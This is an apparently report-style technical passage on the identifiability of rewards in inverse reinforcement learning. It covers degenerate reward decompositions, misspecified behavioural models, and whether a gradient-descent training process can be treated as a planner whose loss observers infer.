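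Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalizing running time as well as length would count against the greedy decomposition, which runs the policy once for every action it compares, but not against the indifferent one, which runs the policy only once. Even the greedy decomposition can be nearly as fast if the behavioural model is allowed to read the reward's source code, detect that the reward is a disguised copy of the policy, and run that copy directly. Requiring the behavioural model and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but one could still use the indifferent decomposition in one group of states and the greedy one in the rest.

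This shows only that the degenerate decompositions are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition "sensible" if it agrees with human judgements about what people want and when they are being irrational. Simplicity favours the degenerate decompositions over the sensible ones only if the sensible ones are more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are, and give informal arguments for this.

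One argument is that a sensible decomposition must describe human biases in detail. In a well-known experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The decomposition must specify how strong this effect is in each situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail is not in the policy. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in standard puzzles about risk, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Two people who knew everything about someone's behaviour could still disagree about which parts of it were mistakes, so a judgment about which parts were mistakes would add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.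 Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, without success.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later post, reduces the case to the claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour. A commenter doubted this because behaviour also contains a lot of detail, most of it unrelated to what anyone wants.

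### The comparison with physics

The same reasoning seems to apply to physics, where scientists do rely on simplicity. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws that act on initial conditions, much as a behavioural model acts on a reward. This split also has degenerate versions. The universe might have begun as an empty void, with laws that specify the whole of history, or its initial conditions might already contain all of history, with laws that do nothing. A program that generates the history can be turned into either version by adding a few instructions.

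The informal arguments also apply to physics. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, physicists have not finished finding them, and they contain more information than the history does, because they also determine what would have happened in other circumstances. If these arguments ruled out using simplicity to find a person's reward, they would also rule out using it to find the laws of nature, and few people would accept that.

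The comparison shows a gap in the argument, because a decomposition can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. In that case, the shortest program for the policy would contain the sensible decomposition, and every degenerate one would be slightly longer because it adds a wrapper. Even a slight difference in length could be enough to favour the sensible decomposition. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a 20-bit wrapper would make a degenerate decomposition about a million times less probable. The NIPS reviewer had a related worry about the draft's formal result, which placed the degenerate decompositions among the simplest N, where N grew exponentially with an unspecified constant. If that constant was large, the result meant little.

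Predicting a person's behaviour doesn't require knowing their reward, just as predicting physical events doesn't require separating them into laws and initial conditions. Physicists do need that separation to work out what would have happened otherwise, but experiments help, because physicists can set up many different initial conditions and check that the same laws hold. Nobody can give a person a different reward and watch the same behavioural model act on it. In training, however, an experimenter can run the same optimizer on many losses.

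Another answer is that the universe may really work by simple laws that apply to any starting state, whereas it would be surprising if a brain had one part that held a reward and another that pursued it. The shortest program for human behaviour is probably structured quite differently, so a sensible decomposition into reward and planning would be a longer description that people impose on it.

A sensible decomposition determines the policy and also which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. If no short calculation gets from the policy to this list of mistakes, a program that produces both must be longer than one that produces only the policy. This answer comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the list would add almost no length if the shortest program for the policy already contained the sensible decomposition. But nobody has found a short way to calculate the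 list from the policy. The NIPS reviewer objected that the draft did not justify its assumption that the list is complex even given the policy, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing.

The conjecture is therefore plausible for humans, but unproved. The problem of the reversed sign remains whether or not it is true. A search for the lowest number takes as many instructions as a search for the highest, so even if simplicity led to the sensible decomposition, it might not settle whether the agent seeks the reward or avoids it. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the search doesn't change the predicted behaviour, but someone who plans to act on the reward most needs to get the sign right.

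### Normative assumptions

People often agree in their judgments of what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. Such assumptions concern which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and no observation of the agent could establish them. Armstrong and Mindermann propose finding a small set of these assumptions, stating them explicitly, and inferring the rest from data. For example, assuming that the agent at least roughly maximizes its reward excludes both the anti-greedy and the anti-rational decompositions.

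One kind of normative assumption concerns the agent's internal workings. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. She may want Bob's money and call because her cards make her the likely winner. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

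If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to distinguish two explanations that her call alone can't distinguish. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the observer has to assume that a variable named for the chance of winning really represents it. That assumption would be much harder to justify for a human brain, which has no labelled variables.

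The choice of assumptions has practical consequences. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may be rational and have wanted the product, or the advertisement may have made them act against their preferences. Both explanations fit everything they do, including what they would have done without the advertisement. A system that adopted the first would conclude that showing people more such advertisements serves them well.

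It is unclear how short a sufficient list of assumptions could be. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if an AI already understands human concepts, it might be enough to point to a collection of psychology research and assume that the research is roughly true. A commenter asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, and the reply was that it would not, but that it would come much closer than other approaches. Another approach is to start from a model of noisy rationality and let it adapt to the agent's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising, but Skalse and Abate report that the researchers who tried it ran into significant practical difficulties.

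### A behavioural model that is slightly wrong

Most users of IRL know something about the agent and assume a behavioural model that they hope is roughly right. Skalse and Abate show, for the three standard models, how wrong this assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

Let g be the true behavioural model and f the one the observer assumes. An agent with reward R follows the policy g(R), and the observer looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f *robust to misspecification* with g if f and g differ and three conditions hold:

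- Every R′ that the observer could find is equivalent to R, whatever R is.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce, so the observer never meets behaviour that the assumed model rules out.
- The assumed model would identify the reward closely enough if it were correct.

Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

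| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong λ |

An observer who assumes the agent is optimal will be misled by a single suboptimal action. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for occasional mistakes by treating the most frequent actions as the best, which is correct for any agent that chooses the best actions most often. If the agent errs as often in important decisions as in trivial ones, the observer will still identify the best actions but will misjudge how much worse the others are. The model also fails when the agent usually makes the wrong choice, such as someone who repeatedly joins a gym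 but then goes home instead of exercising.

Errors in β or λ only change the scale of the inferred reward. In the example, suppose the agent heads for B 90 per cent of the time because λ is about 0.41, but the observer assumes λ is 1. The observer will infer that being in B is worth about 2.4 instead of 1, but will still rank policies correctly.

Errors about the discount factor γ or the environment are far more serious. Skalse and Abate consider behavioural models in which potential shaping never changes the policy, which include all three standard models. They prove that such a model is not robust to even the smallest error in γ, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. They also measure how much the inferred reward can differ from the true one, on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies alike) to 1 (the largest possible difference). Even when the error in γ is tiny,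 there is no guarantee that this difference is below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

In the example, an entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1 heads for B 71 per cent of the time. Its true discount factor is 0.9, but the observer believes it is 0.89. The compatible rewards still have the form λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], and the observer is free to choose v. Setting v(A) = 1,000 and v(B) = 0 gives a reward of about 109 for each step spent staying in A, about 1,000 for moving from A to B, and close to zero for staying in B.

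For an agent that starts in A, this is what the inferred reward implies:

| Discount factor | Value of staying in A | Value of moving to B and staying there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (assumed) | 989 | 997 |
| 0.90 (true) | 1,088 | 997 |

The reward fits the agent's behaviour exactly under the assumed discount factor, but under the true one it makes A better than B. The function v cancels out only if the discount factor is exactly right. Here the error of 0.01 leaves a reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for reaching A, which outweighs the advantage of 0.9 for heading to B. A smaller error in γ could have the same effect if v were larger.

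If the observer then used 0.89 to compute an optimal policy, the two mistakes would cancel and the policy would correctly head for B. An observer who only wants to imitate the agent may therefore never notice the problem. It affects observers who want to know the agent's reward, or who combine the inferred reward with a better estimate of γ.

Mistakes about the environment cause similar errors through S′-redistribution. Suppose the agent on the slippery floor gets from A to B on half its attempts, but the observer thinks it succeeds 51 per cent of the time. By the observer's estimate, a reward of 980 for reaching B and −1,020 for slipping averages zero, so adding it to the inferred reward wouldn't change the behaviour they expect. In fact it averages −20, a heavy penalty for trying. Skalse and Abate prove that the three standard models, and any other model in which S′-redistribution doesn't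 affect the policy, are not robust to any error in the transition probabilities. Here too, these models can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

These are worst-case results. An observer who always chose the smallest compatible reward would avoid the huge numbers in both examples, but that choice is another assumption, and the agent's real reward may not be the smallest.

Small errors in the observed policy, such as those from estimating it with a limited sample, can also mislead the observer. If being in B is worth 0.01 more than being in A, the agent with λ = 1 heads for B about 50.2 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, about 49.8 per cent. These policies are almost identical even though the rewards are opposites. A behavioural model is robust to such errors only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies, and Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous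 model has this property. They add that their proof shows this problem only for rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have, so this result is less worrying than the one about discounting.

Their theorems don't show how large the errors are in typical applications. On that question they cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who used models of human bias from psychology. In those experiments too, a wrong behavioural model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

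## Treating a training process as an agent that plans its updates

The theorems about policies concern agents that seek the most reward over time. One can describe an update rule as a policy, but it is not obvious that a training process resembles such an agent, so the theorems may not apply to training directly.

### Updates as actions

Let θ stand for the list of parameters, and u for one update to it. The translation is short:

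| In a Markov decision process | In training |
|---|---|
| State | The parameters θ, with any stored optimizer state |
| Action | The update u |
| Transition | θ′ = θ + u |
| Policy | The update rule |
| Reward | The unknown objective |

Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, described optimization algorithms in the same way. They treated running any such algorithm as following a fixed policy, where the action is the step and the next location is the old location plus the step. They worked on the forward problem, choosing a reward and searching for a policy that earned it, which gave them a new optimization algorithm.

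The state must include everything the update rule uses. Suppose the loss is ½θ², the learning rate is 0.1, and momentum adds 0.9 times the previous update to each new one. At θ = 1, the next update is −0.19 if the previous one was −0.1, but −0.01 if the previous one was 0.1. An observer who recorded only θ would see two different updates from the same state and might mistake the difference for randomness. Adam's running averages also belong in the state, as does the step count if the learning rate follows a schedule. Each addition also enlarges the set of rewards the observer can't tell apart, because in potential shaping Φ can be any function of the state, including the stored quantities.

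Li and Malik's state also contains the values and gradients of the loss at current and past locations, so one policy can work on many losses. But an observer who could see those gradients would already have direct information about the loss. If the observer sees only the parameters, the policy is a single rule from θ to u, and the loss is an unobserved part of that rule.

### The transfer argument

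With this translation, one can argue that the limits on IRL apply to training:

1. The identifiability theorems of IRL hold for any policy.
2. An update rule is a policy.
3. The objective of a training process is the reward for which its update rule is optimal.
4. Therefore, the updates determine the objective only up to potential shaping.

The claim about "any policy" is too broad. Cao and colleagues proved their theorem for policies that give every action a positive probability. Plain gradient descent always makes the same update from a given θ, so every other update has zero probability and the theorem does not apply. The results for optimal agents fit this case better. Under those results, the class of compatible rewards is larger than shaping alone would make it, so the conclusion understates the ambiguity for deterministic update rules.

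An update rule is a policy if the state includes everything the update depends on. The transition θ′ = θ + u does not limit the size of u, so if the reward depended only on θ, a planner that knew the reward would jump to the best θ in one update and stay there. Training usually takes many small steps, so a planner that behaved like a training process would need a reward that penalizes large updates. On this reading, the learning rate becomes part of the objective, although the programmer regards it as part of the optimizer.

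Most of the difficulty is in the claim that a training process's objective is the reward for which its update rule is optimal. This claim is easiest to examine with an update rule simple enough to solve completely.

### The rule θ′ = 0.9θ

This rule shrinks a single parameter by a tenth at every step, as gradient descent does with η = 0.1 on the loss ½θ². The derivation that follows and the other calculations with one-parameter rules below are original to this report.

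Suppose that at each step a planner pays qθ² for its position and ru² for its update, with q and r positive, and that it minimizes the discounted sum of these costs. Its reward is therefore −(qθ² + ru²). Let pθ² be the lowest total cost it can achieve from θ. This cost satisfies

pθ² = min over u of [qθ² + ru² + γp(θ + u)²]

At the minimum the slope in u is zero, so ru + γp(θ + u) = 0. The update u = −0.1θ meets this condition if γp = r/9. Putting the same update into the equation for pθ² gives p = q + 0.01r + 0.81γp, which simplifies to p = q + 0.1r. Eliminating p leaves

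q/r = 1/(9γ) − 1/10

A planner with this ratio of costs will follow the rule exactly. With γ = 1, the ratio is about 0.011. If r = 1 and the planner starts at θ = 1, its total cost is 0.111. Shrinking the parameter by 20 per cent at each step would raise the cost to 0.142, and shrinking it by 5 per cent would raise it to 0.140.

With γ = 0.9 the ratio is 0.023, and with γ = 0.5 it is 0.122. A small cost on position is enough to make a patient planner move, because getting closer to zero lowers the cost at every later step. The updates are the same in all these cases, so we can't use them to distinguish a patient planner from an impatient one that puts eleven times as much weight on position, relative to the cost of an update.

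If the observer knows γ and insists that the cost has the form qθ² + ru², the updates determine the ratio exactly. Shaping restores the ambiguity because it takes the reward outside that form. Set r = 1 and use the planner's own optimal value function, −pθ², as the potential. The shaped reward is

−qθ² − u² − γp(θ + u)² + pθ² = −(10/9)(u + 0.1θ)²

Both q and γ cancel, so every planner in the family is paired with the same reward. That reward is zero if u = −0.1θ and negative for any other update. It specifies only which update to make, so this is a degenerate decomposition of the greedy kind.

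Adding noise leads to the same conclusion. If the process adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each update, every update has some chance of occurring, so the formula for entropy-regularized agents applies. With v = 0, it gives the reward −(λ/2σ²)(u + 0.1θ)² plus a constant. With noise, we can at least tell how the reward falls off as the update departs from the rule. Without noise we can't, because −|u + 0.1θ| explains the updates as well as the quadratic does.

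### Inverse optimal control

Control engineers asked this question long before IRL existed. They call a policy a *control law*, a rule that sets a machine's inputs from measurements of its state. In *When is a linear control system optimal?* (1964), Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with one input, a linear control law and quadratic performance indices with constant coefficients.

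Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some cost in this restricted family if and only if its *return difference* has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. The return difference measures how far feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components, so the condition is that feedback never makes those effects worse. Some laws fail this condition, so knowing that a law is optimal for such a cost gives information about the law.

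The restriction excludes update rules that overshoot zero. For example, gradient descent on ½θ² with a learning rate of 1.5 follows the rule θ′ = −0.5θ, so the parameter changes sign at every step as it converges to zero. No planner with positive costs qθ² and ru² would do this, because it could move to 0.5θ instead. That point is just as close to zero and takes an update one third as long, and from there the planner could follow the mirror image of its old path at no extra cost. A single parameter that moves continuously towards zero can't overshoot in this way, so discrete steps need a separate criterion, which *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives.

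The restriction disappears if the cost may include a product of state and control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that every linear system whose feedback has no memory is then optimal for some quadratic cost. The overshooting rule, for example, minimizes (u + 1.5θ)², which expands to u² + 3θu + 2.25θ² and so includes the product 3θu. Their result extends to linear feedback with memory, the counterpart of momentum, if the cost may also include derivatives of the control. So whether calling a rule optimal is informative depends on which objectives the observer allows, and the updates don't determine which to allow.

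Later work studied the ambiguity itself. Casti's *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (1980) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two criteria to produce the same optimal feedback law in a fixed system. This is the engineering version of the question of when two rewards are indistinguishable.

A *receding-horizon* controller plans a fixed number of steps, T, carries out the first, and then plans again from the state it reaches. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, studied such controllers for linear systems with quadratic costs, where the observer knows the system and the horizon. The first action is always a linear function of the state plus a constant. With one state variable and one control, two numbers therefore describe the whole policy,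 so no amount of data can identify an objective with three unknowns.

New observations may also become redundant long before the observer runs out of data. Jin and colleagues prove that a new observation is redundant if its state lies in the *affine hull* of the states already seen. For a single parameter, the affine hull is the whole line once the observer has seen two different values. If the policy has no constant term, one observation at a nonzero value is enough, so under θ′ = 0.9θ the observer can learn nothing more about the planner's objective after the first update.

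The planner's horizon matters as much as its discount factor. A planner that looks one step ahead and minimizes qθ′² + ru², where θ′ is the position it reaches, will follow θ′ = 0.9θ if q/r is 1/9, or 0.111. Without discounting, the same update rule requires a ratio of 0.057 for a two-step horizon and 0.011 for an unlimited one.

### Optimal without planning

An inferred objective can still be useful if a planner really produced the behaviour. Jin and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with two state variables. They inferred the cost from eight actions of a controller that planned ten steps ahead, then predicted its actions at 1,000 new states when it planned only four or two steps ahead. The mean error was 0.16 for four steps and 0.38 for two. A policy fitted directly to the same eight actions had errors of 0.70 and 1.86, because it could not account for the shorter horizon.

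Gradient descent has no planning horizon, so with a fixed learning rate its next step doesn't depend on how many updates remain. The planner with costs qθ² + ru² would behave differently. If it knew that the run would end after its next update, it would leave θ unchanged, because the update would add to its total cost and bring no later benefit. Programmers do often reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, but then it is the programmers who are anticipating the end.

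Li and Malik's experiments are further evidence against the planning model. They trained a neural network to choose steps that minimize the total loss over a run, without discounting. They trained it on 90 randomly generated logistic regression problems and tested it on 100 new ones. The learned algorithm did better than gradient descent, with or without momentum, at almost every iteration. Gradient descent is therefore not the best policy for keeping the loss low throughout a run. An observer who assumed that gradient descent plans optimally would have to conclude that its reward was something other than the total loss, even though the programmer had written only that loss.

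A training process may take small steps even if its reward doesn't penalize large ones. Li and Malik's learned policy isn't penalized for large steps, but it can't jump straight to the minimum because it receives only the loss values and gradients at points it has visited. Gradient descent has even less information, since it uses only the slope at one point. The standard behavioural models in IRL assume that the agent knows its reward everywhere, so an observer who uses them will mistake this lack of information for a penalty on large steps.

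One could reply that an agent need not literally compute the optimal plan. On this view, calling something an agent only means that a goal and a tendency to pursue it describe its behaviour well. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the idea to Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They assume that one can describe any physical system either as an agent, which pursues goals, or as a device, which responds mechanically to its inputs. They look for the goal that best explains the observed actions, allowing for occasional random ones, and for the input-output rule that best explains them. They then compare how probable the behaviour is under each description and combine this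 with the observer's prior beliefs.

For θ′ = 0.9θ, this comparison would probably favour the device, because the number 0.9 is enough to predict every update. The planner predicts the same updates but needs a discount factor, a ratio of costs and a planning procedure. An agent description can do better when a single goal explains many different moves, as when an agent finds its way around walls. The 2024 paper notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, so it is unknown what result the method would give for the training of a real network.

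Premise 3 therefore fails as a definition. If the observer allows every reward, each rule is optimal for at least one reward that merely restates the rule. Allowing only some rewards does much to determine the objective in advance. The transfer argument then shows only that if one models a training process as a planner, its updates leave at least the ambiguity that shaping describes.

### What a planner would have to want

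For gradient descent on a general loss, the planning model gives an answer that is more surprising than qθ² + ru². Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2025), in *Gradient Flows as Optimal Controlled Evolutions*, worked in continuous time, where gradient descent with very small steps becomes the *gradient flow* dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). They proved that this flow is the optimal path for a planner that controls its velocity u and minimizes

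∫ (½‖∇L(θ)‖² + ½‖u‖²) dt + L(θ(T))

over a run of length T. The planner pays for the steepness of the loss wherever it is and for its own speed, and pays the loss itself only once, at the end.

The proof resembles the shaping calculation. Along any path, the integral of u·∇L equals the final loss minus the initial loss. One can use this to replace the final loss in the planner's cost, which turns the cost into

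∫ ½‖u + ∇L(θ)‖² dt + L(θ(0))

The planner can't change its starting point, so it minimizes the cost by setting u = −∇L, which makes the integral zero. Minimizing the cost again just means making this update. For the loss ½θ², the squared gradient is θ², so the cost on position looks like a multiple of the loss. For other losses, the squared gradient and the loss can be very different.

The theorem has versions for other optimizers. In one, weighting by the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives makes Newton's method the optimal path. So an observer who assumes that training processes plan their updates would infer different cost functions from two processes that a programmer had given the same loss but different optimizers.

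### Stopping points as goals

Edouard Harris reached a related conclusion without assuming any planning. In his 2020 blog post *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, he asked which quantity gradient descent is "truly optimizing for". Gradient descent stops exactly where every component of the gradient is zero. These points can be minima of the loss, maxima, or *saddle points*, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Because gradient descent stops at all of them, Harris inferred that they are equally good under its true objective. He proposed that this objective is to minimize G, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, which is zero at every stopping point and positive elsewhere.

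The evidence in this argument is the set of stopping points, and the process is assumed to stop only where its objective is as low as possible. This is the assumption of perfect optimality, applied to where the process ends up instead of how it gets there. If we assume instead that the process only moves downhill locally, it can stop at points where its objective has different values. A walker in thick fog who always steps downhill will stop on any level ground, so we can't conclude from where she stops that she is indifferent between a ledge and the valley floor.

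The model also discards the direction of the updates. Gradient ascent on the same loss stops at the same points as gradient descent, so by this argument the two have the same true objective. The square of G, or any other function that is zero at the stopping points and positive elsewhere, would fit as well as G does.

The updates between the stopping points are evidence against G as the objective. Along the gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², which is never positive. Half the squared length of the gradient changes at the rate −∇LᵀH∇L, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and this is positive wherever the loss curves downwards along the gradient. For example, the loss ¼θ⁴ − ½θ² has a maximum at 0 and minima at −1 and 1. If gradient descent starts at θ = 0.1 with a small learning rate, it moves towards 1. The loss falls throughout, but the size of the gradient rises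 from 0.099 to 0.385 before it falls to zero. A process that lowered G at each step would have moved towards the maximum at 0 instead.

In practice, gradient descent can settle at a minimum but very rarely settles at a saddle point, although a saddle may slow it down. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles* (2025) cites a 2016 theorem by Lee and colleagues about *strict* saddles, which are saddle points where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. They proved that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost all starting points if the saddles are isolated and the step size is fixed and small enough.

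Chen, Georgiou and Pavon's theorem shows that G correctly includes a penalty on the size of the gradient throughout the run but omits the final loss. Near the maximum in the example, a planner penalized only for gradient and speed would head for the maximum, where it could rest without penalty. The final loss makes the planner leave, so if the observer drops that term, the same running cost leads to the opposite behaviour.

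Harris soon accepted that the proposed form of G was wrong. A commenter had suggested looking at *stable* equilibria instead, the stopping points to which the process returns after a small disturbance. With a small learning rate, this criterion would keep ordinary minima and exclude maxima and strict saddles, so it would distinguish descent from ascent. It still wouldn't show how the loss at one minimum compares with the loss at another.

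In later comments, Harris preferred to define an objective by what a system does in every possible environment. He relied on a theorem by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an experimenter who can freely vary the environment can recover an optimal agent's reward up to scale and an added constant. Harris noted that the theorem assumes optimal behaviour and a fixed, finite set of states and actions.

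In this translation, a training process's environment is just the transition θ′ = θ + u, which an experimenter could change. Suppose the effect of each update is halved, so that θ′ = θ + ½u. The planner with γ = 0.5 and q/r = 0.122 would change its update from −0.1θ to about −0.058θ, because moving θ the same distance now takes a larger update, which is penalized more. Gradient descent would still compute −0.1θ, which rules out that planner. The reward −(u + 0.1θ)² is consistent with this result and with any other change to the transition, because the best update under it is −0.1θ regardless of what the update leads to. If gradient descent is treated as a planner, varying the environment therefore rules out the informative rewards and leaves one that only restates the update rule.

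## What updates reveal when the process is known to follow a gradient

An observer who treats gradient descent as a planner infers a reward that only restates the update rule. The observer can learn far more from the same updates if they know that the process is gradient descent on some fixed loss, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), and only L is unknown. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this report.

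### From updates to a loss

If the observer knows the learning rate, each update gives the gradient at one point, because ∇L(θ) = (θ − θ′)/η. Adding up the slopes along a path from a to b gives the difference in loss between its ends:

L(b) − L(a) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ

In the first section's example, gradient descent with η = 0.1 moved a parameter from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.57. The two updates give slopes of −3 at 0 and −2.7 at 0.3. Multiplying the average slope, −2.85, by the distance, 0.3, gives a change in loss of −0.855, which matches the true loss, ½(w − 3)², falling from 4.5 to 3.645. Averaging the two slopes is exact here because the slope changes linearly. For other losses, the observer needs small steps or an assumption about how smooth the loss is between the observed points. The observer can't recover the 4.5 itself, since adding 100 to the loss leaves every slope the same, so the updates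 identify the loss only up to an additive constant.

If the learning rate η is constant but unknown, the observer can recover only ηL, up to an additive constant. Doubling the loss and halving the learning rate gives the same updates, so the loss is identifiable only up to a positive factor and an additive constant. The factor is positive because the observer knows that the process descends. Without that knowledge, the observer could not rule out gradient ascent on −L, which would make the same updates, much as an anti-rational agent with a negated reward behaves like a rational agent with the original reward.

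This is still a small class. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that an agent's best choices determine its utility only up to an increasing function, because applying one to the utility doesn't change which choice is best. An observer who saw only where training ended would have the same problem. The updates along the way rule out almost all of these functions. For example, e^L has its minimum in the same place as L and the same downhill direction everywhere, but between 0 and 0.3 the slope of e^L shrinks by 62 per cent, while the observed updates shrink by 10 per cent. The observer can make this comparison without knowing the learning rate, provided it is constant. If the rate could vary from point to point in an unknown way, e^L would be possible again, which is one form of the problem of an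 unknown optimizer.

### Why shaping no longer matters

Adding a function Φ(θ) to the loss changes each gradient descent update by −η∇Φ(θ), so the updates stay the same only where Φ is flat. Reward shaping doesn't change a planner's behaviour because its effects cancel over a whole path. The effects of Φ don't cancel in gradient descent because each update depends only on the slope at the current parameters.

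The contrast is clearest when the potential is the negative loss, Φ = −L. Suppose a planner receives a reward of γΦ(θ′) − Φ(θ) for each update from θ to θ′. If γ is close to 1, this is nearly the amount by which the update lowers the loss. But if L is bounded, every sequence of updates from θ has the same discounted total reward, L(θ), so the planner has no reason to choose updates that lower the loss, even though L determines every step of gradient descent.

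An entropy-regularized agent's policy supplies one number too few per state to determine its reward. A loss, by contrast, has one unknown number at each point, and an update there supplies as many numbers as there are parameters. The observer can use the extra numbers to check that the updates follow a gradient. If two paths between the same points give different changes in loss, the updates are not the gradient of any loss. Part of this advantage over IRL comes from assuming that the objective depends only on the parameters, whereas the rewards in the IRL theorems can also depend on the action and the next state.

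### Where the run never goes

A training run gives gradients only at the points on its path. Suppose the loss is ½θ₁² + cθ₂² and the run starts at θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0. The slope in the θ₂ direction is 2cθ₂, which is zero when θ₂ = 0, so the run never leaves that line. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, θ₁ goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 whatever c is. The updates therefore can't distinguish the floor of a valley (c > 0) from the top of a ridge (c < 0), where the loss falls without limit on both sides.

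The same is true of any added function whose value and slope are both zero along the path. An agent that never visits a state leaves a similar gap in the evidence, as the corridor robot did before the trapdoor was installed. The gap is slightly smaller for gradient descent, because each update gives the slope in every direction, including those the run doesn't take. In the example, the observer knows that the slope across the line is zero, but not how the loss curves in that direction. If the curvature never exceeds M in magnitude, the observer can extrapolate the loss to a distance r from a visited point with an error of at most ½Mr². With M = 200, the error is at most 1 at a distance of 0.1, but it could be 100 at a distance of 1.

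A slight push off the line would distinguish the valley from the ridge. A run that starts at θ₂ = 0.001 reaches about 0.117 after 50 steps if c = −½, and about 0.000005 if c = ½. Training on random batches provides such pushes, but perhaps in only a few directions. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) measured the batch noise in several small image networks and found that it spanned only about 0.3 to 2 per cent of the dimensions.

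If two training runs never come near each other, the observer recovers the loss along each only up to a separate unknown constant, and so can't tell which run reached the lower minimum. If the runs start from the same point and end in different minima, the observer can integrate the gradient along both paths and compare the losses at the two minima.

### Krishnamurthy and Yin's algorithm

Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, get around the coverage problem by observing many learners that start in different places. Their learners climb a reward R instead of descending a loss, which only changes the sign. The method has four steps:

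1. Each learner starts from a random point, drawn from a density π that is positive everywhere, and makes updates θ′ = θ + ε∇r(θ), where ∇r is a noisy estimate of ∇R.
2. The observer sees the successive values of θ and takes their differences, which are the noisy gradients multiplied by ε.
3. The observer keeps a point α of its own and needs the gradient there, but the learners' gradients come from other places. A *kernel*, such as a bell curve of width Δ, gives each gradient a weight that is large if θ is close to α and almost zero if it is far away.
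4. The observer moves α by the weighted gradient plus some random noise, and repeats.

In one version of the algorithm, the move is

α′ = α + μ · (β/2π(α)) · K(θ − α) · ∇r(θ) + √μ · w

where μ is the observer's step size, K is the kernel, w is standard Gaussian noise and β = ε/μ. Dividing by π(α) corrects for the learners' habit of starting more often in some regions than in others. Without this correction, the samples would reflect a mixture of R and π from which R is hard to extract.

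The noise keeps α from climbing to a peak of R and staying there, so α moves over the whole space and spends more time where R is higher. This combination of gradient steps and noise is called *Langevin dynamics*. Krishnamurthy and Yin prove that as the steps get smaller and the kernel narrower, the values of α become samples from a density proportional to exp(βR(α)). The logarithm of this density is βR plus a constant. For instance, if β = 1 and α visits one place about 2.7 times as often as another, R is higher there by 1. The observer doesn't know ε, or therefore β, so the method recovers R up to an additive constant and a positive factor, as direct integration does.

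Krishnamurthy and Yin describe the algorithm as a form of numerical integration for noisy gradients that arrive at random points. An alternative is to round each point to the nearest one on a grid and add up the gradients there, but this is impractical with many parameters because even a grid with only two values per parameter has 2^N points for N parameters, or about 2 × 10³⁷ for N = 124.

They tested the method on a two-parameter objective with two peaks, using 100,000 learners that took 100 steps each. For comparison, they ran an ordinary Langevin sampler, which could evaluate the gradient at any point. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the two methods' distributions differed by 0.012 for one parameter and 0.020 for the other.

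A harder test used a logistic regression with 124 parameters, fitted to the standard "adult" data set. The basic algorithm would have taken far too long, because with so many parameters a learner is almost never close to α and nearly every weight is close to zero. Krishnamurthy and Yin therefore averaged 100 gradients at a time, with weights that add up to 1. For every parameter, the result was close to that of the ordinary sampler. A version that ignored the distance between θ and α did very badly.

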